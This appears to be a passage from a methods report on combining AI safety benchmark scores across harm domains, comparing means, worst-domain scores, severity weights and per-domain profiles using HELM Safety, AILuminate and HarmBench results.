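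One harmful answer refutes the claim that the model will not give this help, even if the prompt is oddly worded, because anyone who wants the help can copy the wording. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of adversarial testing as a kind of "existence proof", which they distinguish from measurement. A badly constructed prompt can therefore expose a real failure even if it should be left out of an average.

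Flaws in the item or the judging can still make a safe answer look like a failure. A mistranslation may have made the request harmless, or the judge may have flagged an answer with no useful content. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the answer provides harmful help. If it does, it is a failure even if the prompt was flawed.

Passing results can't guarantee that a model will always refuse. A model with a 1% chance of complying on each attempt would still refuse 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker who tried 392 times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

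## Combining scores from different harm domains

Most safety leaderboards reduce a model's results to one number, even when results in different harm domains depend on different traits. Combining them can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to read the total as a measurement of one trait. A consumer price index similarly combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol without implying that a single hidden quantity drives all three.

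### Scales and indices

Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, set out two ways in which a group of scores can relate to a construct. In a scale, also called reflective measurement, a trait θ causes every item score x, with some noise e:

xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ

In an index, also called formative measurement, the parts make up the total, and each has a weight w:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

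The items of a scale should correlate because they share a cause, and they are largely interchangeable. If HarmBench lost ten of its 67 cybercrime prompts, a refusal scale built on it would be slightly less precise but would still measure refusal. The parts of an index need not correlate, and none can replace another, so removing privacy from a safety index would change what the index measures.

Scales and indexes also get their weights from different sources. A scale's weights are estimated from the response matrix. The two-parameter model, for example, weights each pass by the item's discrimination. An index's weights express how much each part matters, which factor analysis cannot determine. If an analyst took them from the first principal component, the index would favour domains that vary together among current models, and a domain in which every model failed equally often would get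 no weight, however serious the harm.

Evidence of several traits therefore rules out reading an average as a scale, but not as an index. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is sometimes enough, but point out that it can't show that one model is safer on any particular attribute. An index also needs a justification for its parts and their weights, and each part has to be measured well. If different benchmarks give conflicting results about which models handle privacy well, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, no choice of weights can fix the privacy score.

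### What HELM Safety and AILuminate add up

The HELM Safety total is the unweighted mean of five benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, explain that they chose the five to cover distinct risks, which is how one would choose the components of an index. They say that higher scores indicate less risk, but that the results can't show that any model is safe, because the benchmarks don't cover every risk. Each benchmark counts for a fifth of the total regardless of its size, so one of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests has ten times the weight of one of the 1,000 Anthropic Red Team conversations.

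Scores from different harm domains can have very unequal effects on a combined score even when they are weighted equally. This table uses November 2025 scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

| Model | HELM Safety mean | HarmBench | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
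| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The other four benchmarks barely separate these models, so ranking them by mean score gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by HarmBench. HarmBench accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.14 difference in mean score between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Averaging in the four easy benchmarks also makes the gap look small. Grok 4 has a mean of 0.84 even though it scored only 0.40 on HarmBench.

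The choice of tests affects the combined score as well. Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on a version of HarmBench with automatically generated attack text added to the prompts, and scores fell by an average of 25.9%. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain prompts (0.913 against 0.849) but lower on the prompts with attack text (0.625 against 0.765). Replacing the plain version with the attack version in the mean would have lowered Haiku's combined score by 0.04 relative to GPT-4o mini's.

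AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, reports a system's result as a grade instead of a number (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons first calculates the percentage of the system's responses, pooled over twelve hazard categories, that violate the benchmark's standard. It then divides this percentage by a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

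| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | up to half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language. Pooling the prompts into one score therefore gives each of the twelve hazards equal weight, so financial advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a chemical weapon.

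Pooling can also hide a weakness concentrated in one category. Suppose the reference system violates the standard on 1% of prompts in every category, or 120 prompts in all. A system with 48 violations has a ratio of 0.4 and earns Very Good. If all 48 are in the privacy category, its violation rate there is 4.8%, nearly five times the reference, and its privacy grade is Poor. A careful reader would find this in the grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the hazard grades count each violation under the hazard of the prompt, so if a defamation prompt leads a model to assist a crime, the violation counts as defamation.

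MLCommons is inconsistent about what a grade means. Its FAQ describes Good as a "competitive level of safety" in one place and as the minimum acceptable level in another. A ratio to other models can support the first description, which is about the market, but the second is a value judgement that needs an argument about how much harm is tolerable. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* is more careful, warning that a good grade indicates relative safety, not freedom from risk. Of the fifteen systems it lists under version 1.0, four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Ghosh and colleagues add that errors by the automated judges can mean a system's plausible range spans more than one grade.

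### Means, minimums, weights and profiles

Suppose model A passes 95%, 95% and 50% of the prompts in three harm domains, and model B passes 80% in each. Four ways of combining these scores rank the models differently.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Worst domain | 50 | 80 |
| Third domain has half the weight | 72.5 | 80 |
| Third domain has a tenth of the weight | 90.5 | 80 |

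A and B tie only when the domains have equal weights. B ranks higher if the third domain counts for more than a third of the total, and A ranks higher if it counts for less.

**The mean** lets a high score in one domain offset a low score in another. It suits a developer checking whether this month's version is better overall than last month's, or a buyer who expects a fairly even mix of requests across domains and similar harm from failures in each. It doesn't suit a decision in which one kind of failure is unacceptable however well the model does elsewhere.

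**The worst domain's score** suits a release decision when people who want to cause harm can search for the domain where the model is least safe. This score and the average can rank real models differently. In the AIR 2024 refusal benchmark scores reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), Qwen3 235B has a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.79 against 0.74) but a lower score in its worst category (0.61 against 0.64).

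A minimum also depends partly on chance. If a model's true pass rate is 80% everywhere and each domain has 100 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of three such rates will average about 77%, and the lowest of twelve about 73%, so a benchmark with more domains makes the same model look worse. The lowest score may also come from the domain with the hardest prompts. Setting a separate passing threshold for each domain, based on the harm that failures there would cause, avoids comparing domains.

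**Severity weights** suit a decision-maker who can estimate what failures cost. Yu and colleagues estimate annual copyright damages for GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that resemble jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as an order of magnitude, $10⁴. With the same failure rate but their high-severity figure for damages, $2.9 million, the estimate would be about $1.25 million. The estimate therefore depends far more on the assumed damages than on any difference between models that a benchmark is likely to find.

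Weights also have to fit the question. In their test of how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental-health problems, Yu and colleagues asked experts to turn four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. This is better than assuming equal steps between levels, because the experts judged the third level to be less than half as serious as the fourth. They then weighted the results by exposure. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 14 times as high as Claude Sonnet 5 on potential harm, although both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the gap came from platform share, which the researchers put at 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A public-health agency deciding where to intervene first needs the exposure-weighted score, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should ignore it.

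A reported profile lists each domain's score separately, which suits a publisher whose readers have different uses in mind. A bank can look at the scores for fraud and privacy, while a school can look at those for self-harm and sexual content. The drawback is that readers have more numbers to misread, and some of those numbers may be mostly noise.

### A coherent refusal scale can reward the wrong model

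Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested what happens when a composite combines negatively correlated benchmarks. They formed seven composites from their eight benchmarks and calculated the average correlation between the members of each. They then chose 25 items adaptively and measured how well these items recovered the composite's ranking of models held out of the fit.

| Composite | Average correlation | Recovery from 25 items |
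|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight as scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks. With the original scoring, their average correlation is −0.18 because OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with the other two, which correlate positively with each other. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores, so that refusing counts as a pass, makes all three correlations positive and raises the average to 0.78.

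The gain in recovery follows from the same arithmetic. If each of the three scores has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise correlations, which is 1.9 before the reversal and 7.7 after it. The reversal therefore spreads the models about twice as widely, so the same amount of noise changes their order less. With 25 random items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard also raised recovery for the composite of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the item-selection methods achieved over random choice.

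Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a composite incoherent if its component scores have conflicting directions, and this is true if the composite is meant as a scale. But reversing some scores so that they all point the same way produces a measure of how much a model refuses, and no user wants as much refusal as possible. Three hypothetical models illustrate the problem. One refuses everything, one answers everything, and the third refuses 90% of the requests it should refuse and answers 90% of those it should answer.

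| Score | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal scale (OR-Bench-Hard reversed) | 100 | 0 | 63 |
| Mean of the three benchmarks as scored | 67 | 33 | 90 |
| Half refusal, half over-refusal | 50 | 50 | 90 |

The refusal scale is the most coherent of the three scores, but it gives the top rank to the model that refuses everything. The plain mean puts the discerning model first, but it gives refusal two thirds of the weight only because two of the three benchmarks test it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues object to unweighted averages partly because of this double counting. Giving each behaviour half the weight removes the double counting, and the two indiscriminate models then tie. The equal split is still a choice, and the operators of a service for chemists or for children might reasonably choose different weights.

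A low average correlation therefore affects how a composite score should be interpreted and how many items it needs, but it doesn't justify reversing a benchmark's direction when the original direction describes what people want. AILuminate has the opposite gap because it has no over-refusal component. MLCommons concedes that a system could avoid every violation while producing nothing useful, though it expects such systems to be rare.

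### Would the ranking hold with other benchmarks?

Treating a composite score as a measure of general safety assumes that another reasonable set of benchmarks would rank the models similarly. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, provides a way to estimate how far that is true. It divides the variation in scores into a part due to differences between the models and parts that depend on the testing conditions.

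Gringras applied it to five models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered in four configurations, once directly and three times inside a scaffold, which is software that manages a model's steps. For this design, the coefficient is

G = M / (M + C/4 + B/4 + E/16)

M is the variance of the models' general levels. C is the variance from models responding differently to different configurations, B is the corresponding variance for benchmarks, and E is the remaining variance. The divisors are the numbers of configurations, benchmarks and combinations that the composite averages over. G ranges from 0, where the models' order depends entirely on the testing conditions, to 1, where those conditions make no difference.

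Gringras found a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, which means that their general levels typically differ by 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an error of about 4.5 points from the choice of benchmarks and configurations. Differences between benchmarks were the largest source of random variance, at 58.8%. Extending the design to twelve benchmarks and eight configurations would raise G only to a projected 0.51.

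These estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be nearly worthless or quite dependable. Gringras calculated the interval from 10,000 random draws of five models, with repeats allowed, so a typical draw contains only three or four different models. The main estimate is also sensitive to which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was 0.00 before Gringras excluded some faulty data. Gringras concludes that the composite can't justify a decision to deploy a model but grants that the result doesn't prove its reliability is zero, and five models can't support a stronger conclusion.

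The coefficient is also better suited to a scale than to an index. It treats the four benchmarks as a sample from all the benchmarks that someone might have used, so a model that is strong on bias and weak on sycophancy adds to the error. If a buyer cares about exactly these four behaviours, those strengths and weaknesses are real differences that the index should include. Most of what the formula counts as error would then count as signal, and the reliability would be considerably higher, though the ranking could still change with the configuration.

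Averages over models can mislead in the same way as averages over domains. The scaffold that splits each question into parts changed the five models' average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras proposes replacing the single score with a table of safety rates for each model, using a row for each kind of behaviour and a column for each configuration.

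### When a domain score earns its place

A table like that can easily contain more scores than the data support. Educational testers have the same problem when schools ask for a separate score on every topic in a short exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a test. Suppose we want a model's true privacy score, the score it would get with unlimited privacy prompts. We could estimate it from the observed privacy score or from the observed total. The observed privacy score is worth reporting only if it gives the better estimate.

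We compare the privacy score and the total by how much of the variance in true privacy scores each can predict. For the privacy score, that share is its reliability. For the total, it is the squared correlation with the true privacy score.

In the earlier bifactor example, with three refusal tests in each of three domains, the privacy score predicts 92% of the variance in true privacy and the total score predicts 84%, so the privacy score is worth reporting. If each test had only a fifth as many prompts, its noise variance would rise from 0.2 to about 1. The total would then predict more of the variance in true privacy (75%) than the privacy score would (71%).

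Privacy is equally distinct from the other domains whether there are few prompts or many. With few prompts, however, the total score predicts how a model handles privacy better than the privacy score does, because it averages out more noise and still reflects the model's general tendency to refuse. Haberman also considered estimates that combine the two scores, which can be more accurate than either alone.

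A domain score therefore needs enough prompts and a distinct enough trait. HarmBench's copyright score is a good candidate, with 100 prompts and the most distinct trait in the benchmark. Harassment, with 25 prompts, is a much weaker one. An evaluator would need to estimate the reliabilities to be sure, and those estimates will be rough when the cohort is small. The test also concerns ordinary differences between models, so a single confirmed answer that gives real help with a biological weapon deserves reporting even if the score for that domain fails the test.

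### What to publish with a composite

Readers can check a composite score only if they can see what went into it. HELM Safety releases its verdicts on individual prompts, which allowed Stewart and colleagues to test whether HarmBench measures a single trait. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* collects the responses of 81 models to all 400 prompts in one place. MLCommons releases only a grade report for its official test, to keep developers from learning the hidden prompts. It could keep the prompts secret and still publish a table of passes and failures with a hazard label for each item, which is all that's needed to test how many traits the benchmark measures. Explaining why a particular item gives odd results would still require the item's text.

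Publishers should report domains separately when they measure distinct traits and the scores are reliable enough. MLCommons already has a separate benchmark for jailbreak resistance, which measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. Publishers should also state and justify the weight of each domain, including weights that follow from the number of prompts per domain. MLCommons' rules for quoting a grade are a useful model for labelling scores. They require anyone who states a grade publicly to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result.

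Dates and versions matter because composite scores change meaning as models change. A system that violates AILuminate's standard on 1% of prompts earns Good when the reference rate is 0.8%. If better small models lower the reference rate to 0.5%, the same system drops to Fair even though its behavior hasn't changed. HELM Safety's mean keeps the same formula, but as models approach full marks on more benchmarks, the remaining ones decide the ranking. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis of traits, and check again which parts still distinguish models, whenever the cohort changes substantially.

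### The case for a single number

Ghosh and colleagues defend AILuminate's overall grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system or permit its use, and twelve separate grades don't settle those decisions. There are other arguments for an overall grade. A buyer given separate scores will combine them anyway, probably with weights that nobody has written down. Separate scores also let developers advertise whichever domain they lead in. And when the domains share a strong general factor, as many kinds of harmful request do, the average is the most precise estimate of that factor.

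These are good reasons to publish a total, but not to publish it alone. A yes-or-no decision needs a threshold suited to a particular use, and a hospital and a games company need different thresholds. A total also doesn't prevent selective advertising, because someone chose which domains to include and how to weight them. If the domain scores and weights are published beside the total, readers can use it as it stands or change the weights.

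Publishing the parts also shows which rankings depend on the weights. On AIR 2024, the Future of Life Institute lists these category scores for three models:

| Category | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Content safety risks | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Societal risks | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
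| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 and Claude both beat Grok 4 in every category, so they rank above it under any weights. GPT-5's lead over Claude comes entirely from system and operational risks. Claude moves ahead if that category's weight falls below about 12% and the other three categories share the rest equally. A company that uses a chatbot only to answer customers' questions might well choose such weights, but one that lets a model operate its computer systems probably wouldn't.
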